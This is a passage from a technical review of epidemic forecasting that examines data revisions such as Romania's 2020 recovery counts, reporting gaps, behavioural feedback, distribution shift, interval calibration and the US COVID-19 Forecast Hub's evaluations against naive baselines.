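At the end of August 2020, Romania's government task force still counted cured patients separately from discharged patients without symptoms. Strategic Communication Group's *Comunicat presa 31.08.2020 ora 13.00* (2020) lists 37,869 cured patients and 10,833 discharged patients without symptoms. By 14 September the figures were 43,244 and 11,374, according to *Romania's COVID-19 case count rises by 692 to 104,187* (2020) from the national news agency, Agerpres. Two days later there were no figures because of technical changes to the software that collects the data, according to Agerpres' *Romania's COVID-19 case count rises by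 1,713 to 107,011* (2020).

Romania's total of cured patients rose by 44,991 in four days, to 88,235 on 18 September. Manolache and Popescu (2020), in *Romania's COVID-19 case count rises by 1,527 to 110,217*, attribute the new figure to a revision of the data by the health ministry and the national coordination centre. Adding the patients without symptoms to the cured would explain only a quarter of the rise.

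Total recoveries showed no comparable jump in October. They stood at 89,771 on 20 September (Strategic Communication Group, *Buletin de presă*, 2020), 118,912 on 12 October (Lepădatu, *2.069 new cases of people infected with SARS-CoV-2 in Romania*, 2020) and 134,395 on 20 October (Agerpres, *Romania's SARS-CoV-2 case count rises by 3,400 to 186,254*, 2020). They rose by an average of fewer than 2,000 a day in both intervals.

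The revision changes every rate in the SIRD equations. In the table, the infectious group is the number of cases minus cured patients and deaths. The calculations assume about 4,200 deaths by 14 September and 1,500 new cases a day on both dates.

| Romania, 2020 | 14 September | 18 September |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to date | 104,187 | 110,217 |
| Cured to date | 43,244 | 88,235 |
| Infectious, by subtraction | about 56,700 | 17,622 |
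| Estimated β | 0.026 | 0.085 |

The estimated β more than triples, although the number of new cases is the same. The recovery rate γ changes even more. In the two weeks before 14 September, about 380 patients a day were recorded as cured, less than 1% of the infectious group, which would mean an infectious period of about five months. If the whole revision is assigned to one day, γ is 0.79 that day, which would mean an infectious period of about 30 hours. In the two days after the revision, about 770 patients a day recovered, which gives a γ of 0.044 and an infectious period of 23 days.

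Petrica and Popescu spread the extra recoveries over the preceding days in proportion to the recoveries already recorded there, which roughly doubles each earlier figure. This is better than leaving the spike in, since a fourteen-day mean would have turned it into 3,200 extra recoveries a day for two weeks. The correction assumes that the agency had missed the same share of recoveries since the spring, which nobody has shown. Their estimates for the summer of 2020 also depend on a revision from September, so a modeller could not have calculated them at the time.

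### Series that stop

A zero that stands for a missing report, like those in Romania's recovery series, can distort estimates because a model treats it as a measurement. In the first section's example city, Re is 2.65, but if the agency publishes 0 recoveries that day, only the 20 deaths count as removals and the estimated Re rises to 2,700/20 = 135.

Marking such days as missing is safer. A PINN can leave them out of the data part of its loss and still apply the epidemic equations to them. During the gap, however, the estimated recovery rate depends on the equations and on how smoothly the network's output changes, not on recovery data. An LSTM needs a value at every step, so a modeller has to fill the gap first. The usual method, drawing a straight line between the values on either side, again uses data that was not yet available during the gap.

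Some series continue with fewer contributors. US hospitals had to report COVID-19 admissions to the federal government until the end of April 2024 and again from 1 November, but reporting was voluntary in between. If hospitals with half of all admissions stopped reporting over one week while the epidemic was flat, the reported national total would fall at a rate of 0.099 per day. With γ = 0.1, the estimate of Re would be 0.01, as if transmission had almost ended. If the same hospitals resumed reporting over one week in November, the estimate would be 1.99.

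A modeller can avoid both errors by comparing only hospitals that reported in both weeks, but those hospitals may not be typical. Large hospital groups with automated reporting are probably more likely to keep reporting voluntarily than small rural hospitals. For a network trained on national totals up to April 2024, the six months of partial data are a different series, even though the name is unchanged.

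### Wastewater as a check on the reporting fraction

People shed the virus into sewage whether or not they take a test, so its concentration in wastewater doesn't depend on ρ. If the concentration is proportional to the number of infectious people, it grows at the same rate as I, and subtracting that rate from the growth rate of reported cases gives the growth rate of ρ. For example, if ρ rises from 20% to 30% in a week while infections are flat, the concentration stays level and cases grow at 0.058 per day entirely because of reporting.

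The main weakness of wastewater data is the assumption that virus concentration is proportional to infections. Rain dilutes the samples, and a new variant or a vaccination campaign can change how much virus an infected person sheds. If shedding drops by 20% within a week, the concentration falls at a rate of 0.032 per day with no change in infections, which produces an error of 0.32 in Re. Wastewater therefore works best alongside case counts, which have different sources of error. A sudden jump that appears in cases but not in sewage probably comes from reporting.

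### Surveillance as part of the model

Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, propose to include reporting in the model itself. A world model is a learned simulator that keeps a hidden state of its environment and predicts how actions change it. Their version has one equation for the epidemic and one for the data:

xₜ₊₁ ~ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ)

oₜ ~ Ω(oₜ | xₜ, aₜ₋₁)

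Here x is the true, unobserved state of the epidemic, a is what the government does, and o is the published data, such as case counts, hospital admissions or wastewater measurements. The symbol ~ means that the left side is a random draw from the distribution on the right. Most models in the earlier sections have only the first equation and treat the data as the state, or as a fixed fraction of it. Under the second equation, a decision to open test sites can raise the counts without changing the epidemic.

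Memon and colleagues cite a Kenyan study in which 12% of people said they did not wear a mask, while observers found that nearly 90% didn't. In their simulation, when people misreport vaccination and mask use, the authorities overestimate compliance. They then impose weaker or later measures, and the reproduction number takes longer to fall below the threshold.

The two equations show where a reporting change belongs, but a modeller still has to learn both from the same data. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that true infections, behaviour and reporting are hard to separate, which is the identifiability problem again in a model with many more parameters. Their training objective, as printed, also leaves the government's action out of the data term, although the second equation is meant to model how the data depend on that action.

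Their experiments instead test policies proposed by language models. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on data from the 50 US states from January 2021 to late 2022 to predict next week's trend in hospital admissions as one of five categories. Two other language models proposed policies for six weeks from 5 September 2022, and the fine-tuned model simulated the outcome. Admissions fell by 46.5% under GPT-4o-mini's policies and by 39.1% under Qwen-7B's, compared with 37.1% under the policies the states had actually adopted. The reductions for the proposed policies come from the simulator, so they are only as reliable as it is.

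The training period includes the spread of home tests, so confirmed cases in early 2021 and late 2022 represent different shares of infections. Memon and colleagues don't measure whether their model detects this. In a separate example with earlier vaccination and stricter mask rules, they convert infections into admissions with a fixed ratio, which assumes that reporting doesn't change.

One could test such a model directly by simulating an epidemic, changing ρ partway through, and checking whether the estimated ρ or the estimated β changes. The closest experiment among the learned methods is by Ward and colleagues, who moved 5% of weekend infections to Monday. That distortion is small and repeats every week, while the one in Hubei happened once and multiplied the day's count by eight.

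## Changes in transmission after the training data end

A forecast can fail even when every count is correct if transmission changes after the last training day. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the new data follow different patterns from the training data. In an epidemic, the causes include lockdowns, changes in people's behaviour and new variants.

### Few turning points to learn from

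A year of daily counts gives a network hundreds of training examples, but a year with two waves has only two peaks. Neighbouring examples overlap and come from the same wave, so the network gets many examples of growth continuing and very few of growth stopping.

Training favours forecasts that continue the recent trend. Suppose cases grow by 5% a day for 60 days, then fall by 5% a day once a lockdown starts. Of the 60 growing days, 59 came before another day of growth and one came before a fall. After a growing day, the forecast with the smallest squared error is the average of these outcomes, (59 × 5% − 5%)/60, or about 4.8%. A network whose only input is recent growth therefore forecasts almost unchanged growth after every growing day, including the last one before cases fall.

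Whether a network can forecast a peak also depends on what causes the peak. When susceptible people run out, growth slows for weeks beforehand and a network can learn to recognise this, but the counts before a sudden lockdown contain no sign that it is coming.

### Lockdowns, variants and immune escape

Re depends on β and the number of susceptible people, S. Lockdowns and cautious behaviour lower β, and a more transmissible variant raises it. A variant that escapes immunity can infect people who have recovered or been vaccinated, so it enlarges S. The SIRD equations cannot represent this, because nobody returns to the susceptible group. SIRS lets people return only at a steady rate, while an immune-escape variant can make many people susceptible again within weeks.

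Case counts alone may not show whether a new variant is more transmissible or better at escaping immunity. Suppose 500,000 people in a city of 1,000,000 are susceptible, β is 0.2 and people leave the infectious group at a rate of 0.1 per day, so that Re is 1. One new variant raises β to 0.3. Another leaves β at 0.2 but can infect half of the immune people, which raises the number of susceptible people to 750,000. Both variants have an Re of 1.5 and the same early growth. If nothing else changes, the more transmissible variant infects about 291,000 people and the immune-escape variant about 437,000. A SIRD model that still assumed 500,000 susceptible people and was fitted to the early growth of the immune-escape variant would put β at 0.3 and underestimate the wave by a third.

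A new variant can also spread for weeks while total cases fall. Suppose an old variant causes 9,900 cases a day, falling exponentially at a rate of 0.05 per day, and a new one causes 100, growing exponentially at 0.1 per day. The total falls for 26 days before it starts to rise. On day 20 it is about 4,400 a day, and a forecast that continues the past week's decline predicts about 2,200 for day 40, when the true figure is about 6,800. Genetic sequencing would give a warning, because the new variant already makes up 17% of cases on day 20.

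A model can miss a rise in admissions even when its input warns of a new variant. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiEvolve*, tested a language model trained on data up to May 2021 to classify the trend in each US state's COVID-19 hospital admissions. For Florida in the week of 13 June 2022, the input described BA.5 as an emerging variant that was better at evading antibodies. Admissions had been stable in four of the previous five weeks, and the model forecast another stable week, but admissions rose.

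### Behaviour that responds to the epidemic

In Northeastern University's *COVID data revolutionized disease projection models. Northeastern researchers explain what’s next* (2025), epidemic modeller Alessandro Vespignani contrasts epidemics with the weather. Opening an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, but people change the course of an epidemic when they avoid crowds. During COVID-19, people began avoiding crowds before governments required it.

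Rising cases make people more careful, which lowers β and then cases. When cases fall, people relax and β rises again. Publishing an alarming forecast can also lower β by leading people to stay at home, so the predicted peak may never arrive even though the forecast was reasonable when it was made.

In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (2026), Pant, Lalovic and colleagues add this feedback to an SEIR model with deaths. In one version, the transmission rate falls exponentially as daily deaths rise:

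β(t) = β₀ × e^(−ζμI)

Here μI is the number of deaths per day and ζ measures how strongly people react to them. With ζ = 0.05, 10 deaths a day reduce β to 61% of its starting value, and 50 reduce it to 8%.

If β₀ is 0.3 and people leave the infectious group at 0.1 per day, Re reaches 1 at about 22 deaths a day, and deaths settle at that level while nearly everyone is susceptible. If people later tire of precautions and ζ halves, deaths settle at about 44 a day. A network trained on the first plateau has no data from which to predict the second.

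Pant and colleagues fitted four models to deaths in 20 US locations from March to July 2020, one with constant β and three with feedback. Each feedback version fitted better than the constant-β model in at least 18 locations. The constant-β model gave a lower R0 everywhere, with a median gap of 1.26 from the feedback version that combines two response formulas. It also predicted more total infections, by up to 7.9 percentage points of the population. Both differences arise because a single β has to cover the fast rise before people reacted and the slower spread afterwards.

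When Pant and colleagues simulated epidemics with feedback, the constant-β model showed the same two biases. This supports their explanation, although the real R0 in the 20 locations is unknown. They also chose locations where the first wave had clearly peaked and declined, which a forecaster can't check in the middle of a wave.

### SL-BiLEM

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, put behaviour inside an SEIR model as one of several factors that multiply the transmission rate:

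β(t) = β₀ × policy factor × media factor × compliance factor

Each factor is 1 minus the product of a maximum reduction and a signal between 0 and 1. The policy signal measures how strict current restrictions are, and the media signal adds up the effects of news events, which fade over about two weeks. A language model can extract both signals from documents, but it doesn't make the forecast.

A small neural network with 16 hidden units calculates compliance from recent cases and policy strictness. Its weights can't be negative, so compliance never falls when cases or policy strictness increase. Training also penalises abrupt changes in the compliance factor and limits how much it can change in a day. These constraints make the network less able to fit noise.

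With the default settings, restrictions can reduce β by at most 50%, and compliance can reduce it by at most a further 40%. If β₀ is 0.3 and there is no media effect, a lockdown with strictness 0.9 and compliance 0.5 gives β = 0.3 × 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.132. Because cases depend only on the product of these factors, many combinations of β₀ and policy effect fit equally well if restrictions never change during training. Wang and colleagues found that changing β₀ by 20% changed the estimated effect of a policy by up to 114%, although the ranking of policies stayed the same in 95% of their runs.

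SL-BiLEM had the lowest forecast error of the models compared on a cruise ship and at a boarding school, each with only about two weeks of data. In a school district in Illinois, its RMSE was 7.12, slightly worse than the 6.93 of an SEIR model in which β drops once cases pass a threshold.

Wang and colleagues also forecast the Illinois data 7, 14 and 28 days ahead. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) did best at the short horizons but lost its advantage at 28 days, while SL-BiLEM's error stayed stable. The series has 47 observations over less than three months, so it contains few separate 28-day periods for testing.

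In the main test of an intervention, the models were trained on 20 days with mild restrictions and tested on the next 15, which began with a sudden strict lockdown.

| RMSE | Ordinary test | Lockdown test |
|---|---|---|
| TCN | 7.32 | 90.9 |
| Prophet (trend and seasonal patterns) | 10.76 | 59.2 |
| EARTH (neural ODE) | 8.85 | 34.2 |
| SEIR with a drop in β at the intervention | 9.95 | 21.9 |
| SL-BiLEM | 7.12 | 10.9 |

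SL-BiLEM's error rose by 53% and the TCN's by 1,142%. The comparison is uneven because SL-BiLEM has an input for the strictness of the lockdown and a formula for its effect, while the TCN works from past counts. Even the simple SEIR model, which is given the date of the intervention, did much better than the TCN. Much of SL-BiLEM's advantage therefore probably comes from the policy information rather than the compliance network.

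The ordinary errors in the table are for the Illinois schools, but Wang and colleagues don't identify the source of the lockdown series. If it is a different series, the percentages also reflect the difference between the two datasets. If it is a simulation in which restrictions multiply β, SL-BiLEM has a further advantage because its equations have the same form.

### Detecting a sudden change

A modeller who can't predict a change can still try to detect it quickly. Cori's method, described in the first section, assumes that the reproduction number is constant within a sliding window, often seven days. After a sudden drop, the window still includes days before the drop, so the estimate falls gradually.

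*Conditional Inverse Learning of Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers Inference* replaces the window with a neural network. The network estimates the reproduction number from the date and the preceding days' counts. The expected count for the day is this number multiplied by the weighted sum of earlier infections, and training maximises the probability of the reported counts. A second output estimates the chance that a zero count is a reporting failure. The loss penalises jumps in the reproduction number but still allows large ones.

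The paper simulates 100 epidemics for each of three situations and measures how long each method's estimate of the reproduction number takes to cross 1 after the first change. EpiNow2, a statistical package, assumes that the reproduction number changes smoothly.

| Median delay in time steps | One change | Two changes | Two changes, with missing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional inverse learning | 1 | 1 | 5 |
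| Cori's method | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| EpiNow2 | 8 | 47 | 52 |

The network responded faster but was slightly less accurate. With one change in transmission, its mean absolute error was 0.28, compared with 0.22 for the other two methods. Its advantage over Cori's method nearly disappeared when the simulation replaced some counts with zeros.

With one change in transmission, the network missed the drop in one of the 100 simulations. More than half of that epidemic's daily counts were zero, and the highest was 4 according to the main text, or 3 according to the appendix. With so few cases, a run of zeros could result from lower transmission or from chance, and the network's estimate stayed flat. Cori's method missed none of the 100 drops, but in this epidemic its estimate of the reproduction number swung between about 0.5 and 3, so it would have crossed 1 whether or not transmission had changed.

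A median delay of one step is also optimistic for real surveillance because the simulated counts have no reporting lag. If the network trained on each complete series, as in the paper's retrospective estimates for real outbreaks, it could also use data from after the change to locate the drop, and those data aren't available in real time.

### Intervals that are too narrow for larger peaks

Many forecasts include a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. Modellers often set its width from past errors. If 90% of past forecasts were within 20 cases of the truth, the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 20. This interval is too narrow when a larger wave arrives, because errors usually grow with the number of cases.

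Shukla, Panja and colleagues (2026), in *TREA-Net*, corrected an existing network's weekly dengue forecasts for Mexico and Malaysia using an epidemic model that includes temperature and rainfall. They trained the correction on long records from Colombia and Nicaragua, then fitted just two numbers to the first 78 or 104 weeks of data from each target country. The correction reduced the mean absolute error of TiRex, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of time series, by 7.1% on average.

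With 104 weeks of data, the nominal 90% intervals covered about 87% of outcomes in Mexico and 81% in Malaysia. Coverage was about the same without the correction. Shukla and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a shift from validation periods with few cases to test periods with larger peaks. It occurred even though their method updates the interval width as new errors come in.

Coverage may be much worse at the peaks than on average. Suppose 85% of the Malaysian forecasts were for quiet weeks and the intervals covered 90% of those outcomes. For overall coverage to be 81%, the intervals would have covered only 30% of outcomes in the remaining weeks, when hospitals most need to know the range.

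*EPI-SST* (2026) reports that the competing models' intervals also consistently covered too few outcomes for influenza-like illness in the 2019–20 season, which ended with the arrival of COVID-19. The paper's own model combines a Transformer with the equation that links new infections to earlier ones. Over three training runs, it reduced the calibration error (the gap between stated and actual coverage) by 57% compared with the best competitor, but its point forecasts were only about as accurate.

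### Mobility and policy data

Data on people's movements can reveal a change in β before it appears in reported cases. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* found that, in Austin, Texas, a model with mobility data gave the best combination of accuracy and precision around surges. Without those data, its forecasts became much more uncertain.

Mobility is only a proxy for infectious contacts. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, used the first COVID-19 wave in nine places to compare a model driven by Google mobility reports with two that calculate the behavioural response from the epidemic itself. One of these two, in which some susceptible people become cautious, fitted weekly deaths with the lowest error in seven places, and its forecasts of up to four weeks were often as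 good as or better than the mobility model's. After a penalty for extra parameters, however, the mobility model ranked first in five places.

In Bogotá and in Gauteng, South Africa, mobility dropped early in 2020 in response to global emergency measures. The mobility model therefore estimated Re to be below 1 in March or April, but cases and deaths went on to rise.

Even good mobility data describe only the past. *The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission* reports that a Dutch model forecast the number of infections accurately only during long periods without changes in restrictions. Accuracy dropped in the first week after a change and recovered in the second. The paper attributes the drop mainly to missing information about the most recently infected people.

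To forecast further ahead, a modeller has to assume what people will do. *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* updated its model every week but kept mobility, indoor contacts and reporting rates fixed within each forecast. Bousquet and colleagues kept mobility fixed for ten weeks. TREA-Net has to assume future weather, and uses the average temperature and rainfall for each week of the year, which leaves out the unusually hot or wet seasons that may cause an unusual outbreak.

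Governments often announce policy changes in advance, so these changes are easier to include in forecasts than shifts in behaviour or new variants. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used disease data from Thailand to test a pretrained model that adapts to new data without retraining. Every version of the model received the expected direction of the policy's effect, and some also received the policy's date. Including the date reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, because without it the model extended the old trend. The benefit faded as data from after the change came in.

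### Frequent retraining

Retraining can help only once the data include the new pattern. Lu and colleagues compared three versions of their language model on 81 weekly rounds of forecasts for the 50 states, from June 2021 to December 2022. One stayed fixed, one received periodic training updates, and one kept its weights fixed but received a record of its past errors and rules drawn from them. The model chose among five categories, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase.

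| Correct trend forecasts, by dominant variant | Delta and earlier | BA.1 | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 58.7% | 71.3% | 64.2% | 43.1% | 45.6% | 56.1% |
| Periodic retraining | 58.7% | 70.0% | 62.5% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 56.6% |
| Record of past errors | 62.4% | 75.1% | 68.7% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 62.9% |

Retraining improved accuracy by about three percentage points in the BA.5 and BQ.1 periods but slightly reduced it in the BA.1 and BA.2 periods. The fixed model did best during BA.1, so a new variant doesn't always make forecasts worse. BA.1 caused a steep wave, and a trend that lasts for weeks is probably easier to classify than small changes around a stable level.

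The record of past errors helped more. For Florida in June 2022, it included a rise in neighbouring Georgia a week earlier and a rule linking new variants to rising admissions, and the model correctly forecast an increase. Lu and colleagues report that this version took two weeks to recover after a new variant, while the other two took five. They count a version as recovered once it reaches its own later accuracy in the new period, so it can recover to a much lower accuracy than it had before. The default settings scored higher on the test weeks than every alternative they tried, which suggests that part of the gain may come from tuning. The worst alternative still scored 61.2%, well above the fixed model.

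None of these methods predicts which policy a government will choose next month, and that choice may depend on the forecast. Suppose 10,000 people are infectious, nearly everyone is susceptible and people leave the infectious group at a rate of 0.1 per day. If β stays at 0.12, about 17,500 people will be infectious after 28 days. If a lockdown halves β tomorrow, there will be about 3,300. A modeller can publish both figures, each with its assumption. Averaging them into a single forecast gives about 10,400, which is far from the outcome in either case.

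## Results against simple baselines, in real time and in benchmarks

A public health agency that wants one forecast instead of two scenarios can ask for a range of likely values, which anyone can score once the outcome is known. The score is fair only if the forecaster submits the range before the outcome is known, using only the data available that day. Otherwise the forecaster can choose settings to fit the outcome or use counts that were corrected for backfill later. The score also needs a naive baseline for comparison, because an error of 5% is poor if the series moved by only 2%.

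In a live test, modellers submit their forecasts before the outcome is known. In a retrospective test, they produce the forecasts later, and even if they use only old versions of the data, they still know how the epidemic went.

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested weekly forecasts from dozens of teams in real time. Its baseline uses the latest week's count as the central forecast for each of the next four weeks, with a range based on past week-to-week changes in the counts.

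### Coverage and the weighted interval score

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals. A good 95% interval has a coverage of about 95%. Coverage alone is easy to cheat, since an interval from zero to the whole population always contains the outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, therefore recommend scores that also penalise width. For an interval from l to u with a stated coverage of 1 − α, and an outcome y, the interval score is:

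IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

Lower interval scores are better. Suppose a 95% interval runs from 80 to 120 and the outcome is 150. Because α is 0.05, each case between the interval and the outcome adds 40 points. The score is 40 for the width plus 40 × 30 for the miss, or 1,240. An interval from 60 to 160 would have scored 100. If the outcome had been 100, the narrow interval would have scored 40 and the wide one still 100. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by publishing the interval they believe in.

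The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median forecast m:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

K is the number of intervals. The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ in the interval score, so each missed interval adds the distance of the miss plus a small penalty for its width. If the forecast above also has a median of 100 and a 50% interval from 90 to 110, the three terms are 25 for the median, 45 for the 50% interval and 31 for the 95% interval. They sum to 101, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 40.4. With a median and no intervals, the WIS is the absolute error, which here is 50. The WIS is in the units of the data, such as cases or deaths.

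Earlier forecasting contests scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, which can rank forecasts differently from the WIS. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a sharper one with a mean of 80, when the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score is slightly better for the first, because its wider spread gives 190 a higher probability. The WIS, where lower is better, is 87.8 for the second and 103.9 for the first, because the second's values are closer to 190. The second forecast was more useful for planning hospital beds.

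Teams also skip weeks, and a team that forecast only in June 2021, when cases were low, would have a misleadingly good average score. The relative WIS corrects for this by comparing each pair of models only on the forecasts that both made, dividing one model's average score by the other's. A model's skill is the geometric mean of its ratios, and dividing it by the baseline's skill gives the baseline a score of 1. A relative WIS of 0.8 means about 20% less error than the baseline. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater data, uses ARIMA as its baseline, so its relative scores aren't comparable with the hub's.

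### 9.7 million forecasts of US cases

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated the hub's forecasts of weekly cases from 28 July 2020 to 21 December 2021, one to four weeks ahead. Of about 15 million forecasts from 67 teams, they kept 9.7 million from teams that had covered enough places and at least half of the weeks. About 97% of the forecasts they kept were for counties. The state-level results use 280,132 forecasts and the national results use 5,136.

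Seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. The paper's abstract says that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, which doesn't match the state-level count. The six models that beat it at both levels were the hub's ensemble (the median of all submitted forecasts), LNQ-ens1, USC-SI_kJalpha, LANL-GrowthRate, Microsoft-DeepSTIA and CU-select.

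The intervals were much too narrow. Only LNQ-ens1's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at the national, state and county levels, and some models' coverage was as low as 23%. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any level. Forecasts were also worse for small counties than for large ones, and four weeks ahead than one.

Coverage fell most during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when people most needed the forecasts. In those phases, the coverage of 95% intervals dropped below 50%. In November 2020, even the ensemble's forecasts for the following week had coverage below 50%. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures of this kind. In the last set it posted, case numbers in most places fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval at every horizon,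 and the weighted interval score (WIS) was the highest of the whole period.

Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks by whether the reproduction number was above or below 1. Models generally forecast too few cases while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. Forecasts of an increase were most common at the peaks. We would expect this pattern from models that continue the recent trend, as the previous section explained.

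The baseline beat most teams while cases were rising or falling, even though it always forecasts no change. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wider intervals. Suppose a state has 1,000 cases this week and 1,500 four weeks later. The baseline forecasts 1,000 with a 95% interval of 500 to 1,500. A model correctly forecasts growth, with a median of 1,200, but gives an interval of 1,100 to 1,300. If only the median and this interval are scored, the baseline's WIS is 183 and the model's is 237 (lower is better). With an interval of 900 to 1,600, the same model would have scored 112. Teams could have improved their scores a great deal by widening their intervals, without forecasting the direction any better.

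Changes in reporting don't seem to explain the poor results. When Lopez and colleagues left out weeks whose counts were later revised, their results barely changed. Leaving out the roughly 3% of weeks with outlying counts, and the week after each, also made little difference. These checks would not detect a slow change in the reporting fraction ρ, such as the one that home tests caused.

### Neural networks among the entrants

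Microsoft-DeepSTIA was the clearest success for neural networks in the case forecasts. It is a deep network that learns patterns across places and time, and it beat the baseline at both state and national level. LNQ-ens1, which did best by most measures, combined three machine-learning models with weights that its team chose by hand each week. The team submitted forecasts for only about two-thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave and the one that followed.

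Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because current cases help predict later deaths. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' live forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Eighteen of the models beat the baseline. The table shows results for a selection of them, for the 50 states and one to four weeks ahead.

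| Model | Type | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combination of submitted models | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Epidemic equations | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| Karlen-pypm | Epidemic equations | 0.64 | 86% | 47% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Neural network | 0.75 | 84% | 41% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | Simulation of spread between places | 0.77 | 71% | 37% |
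| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | 0.78 | 77% | 42% |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | GLEAM simulation with a neural correction | 0.83 | 91% | 70% |
| LANL-GrowthRate | Statistical | 0.85 | 83% | 38% |
| Hub baseline | Repeats the latest value | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Epidemic equations | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |

GT-DeepCOVID, from Georgia Tech, was among the seven best individual models. Kamarthi and colleagues corrected its forecasts for backfill, under the name GT-DC. The two best individual models used epidemic equations, but so did one of the worst, so the type of model is a poor guide to its accuracy. Cramer and colleagues also found that extra data sources, such as mobility, did not by themselves make a model accurate.

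DeepGLEAM, which uses a neural network to correct the errors of the GLEAM simulation, offers the closest comparison between a mechanistic model and the same kind of model with a network attached. DeepGLEAM's 95% intervals had much better coverage than GLEAM's, but its 50% intervals contained 70% of outcomes, so they were too wide, and its relative WIS was slightly worse. This is only a rough measure of what the network added, because the two teams didn't submit for exactly the same weeks, and the simulation behind DeepGLEAM may have differed from the one MOBS submitted.

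The hub's results can't show whether neural networks forecast better than other models, and the hub's designers didn't set out to test that. Teams changed their methods during the pandemic and often described them only briefly. Nobody removed model components one at a time to see what each contributed.

The baseline was harder to beat at shorter horizons. Eleven models beat it one week ahead, when its average weighted interval score (WIS) was 35.8, and 19 beat it four weeks ahead, when its average WIS was 70.1. Papers that test forecasts one day or one week ahead therefore have the greatest need to report a naive baseline, because counts have had little time to change. For the two teams that submitted 20-week forecasts for all 50 states, the error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times the error at one week.

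The ensemble was the only model that beat the baseline in every location. It rarely made the best forecast, but it ranked in the top half of models more than 75% of the time. Like its members, it did poorly at turning points, forecasting too few deaths as waves grew and too many as they shrank. In some waves, such as those in Florida and North Dakota, its 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes.

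### A live test of learned transmission rates

The Google and Harvard forecasting model is closer to the hybrids in the earlier sections. It is an SEIR model with extra groups for undocumented infections and hospital patients. Trained functions calculate the rates of movement between groups from data such as mobility, weather, test results and government restrictions. For *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*, Arık, Shor and colleagues (2021) published the model's forecasts daily for eight weeks in the US and Japan and scored each one 28 days later.

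| Average percentage error over 28 days | US, national | US, average state | Japan, national |
|---|---|---|---|
| New deaths | 7.1% | 24.2% | 28.8% |
| New cases | 18.6% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Cumulative deaths | 1.4% | 5.4% | 9.8% |
| Cumulative cases | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.1% |

Percentage errors in cumulative totals look small, as they did for Javid and colleagues, so the figures for new deaths and cases are more informative. For cumulative deaths, the model had a lower mean absolute error than 32 of the 33 models it was compared with, and 13 of those differences were statistically significant. It ranked lower for cases, where none of the differences were significant. Arık and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent testing and reporting, and they had also given cases less weight in training. Their hospital forecasts had the lowest error of nine models, but their forecasts of the national number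 of patients were still wrong by 59% on average.

Arık and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. The largest gain came from feeding the model a blend of real counts and its own earlier forecasts during training, so that it learns to handle its own errors. This reduced the error for deaths by about 35%. Learning the rates from data, instead of holding them constant, reduced it by only 1.6%, with an uncertainty of 2.9 percentage points, so there may have been no gain. They retrained the model daily, which probably helps to explain this, because even a constant rate is updated every day.

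An eight-week test is short and can't include many turning points, but few of the neural models that estimate transmission rates have had a comparable test. Bousquet and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Kumar and Susan all scored their LSTMs on past data, and Bousquet and colleagues used random test days. Deng published a forecast of the US epidemic before the outcome was known but did not score it afterwards. Most of these papers also don't compare their model with a forecast that repeats the latest value, so we can't tell how much of their accuracy came from a slowly changing series.

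One exception is an encoder-decoder network that forecasts cases, deaths and reproduction numbers for US counties 30 days ahead. According to *A seq2seq model to forecast the COVID-19 cases*, the network's county case forecasts went into the CDC's ensemble from 4 January 2021. Its forecasts of the reproduction number were less accurate than its case forecasts, and they are harder to check because the "true" value is another model's estimate.

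### Live influenza forecasts

The CDC also runs a live influenza forecasting contest called FluSight. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) evaluated its forecasts of weekly hospital admissions, one to four weeks ahead. Six of 23 models beat the baseline in the 2021–22 season, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The target was new in 2021–22, so teams had little data to train on, which may explain part of the improvement. The ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23.

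These results are better than those for COVID-19 cases, although most of the influenza models did worse than the baseline in one of the two seasons. Influenza epidemics follow a broadly similar curve every winter, so data from past seasons are more useful for forecasting than data from the first two years of a new virus.

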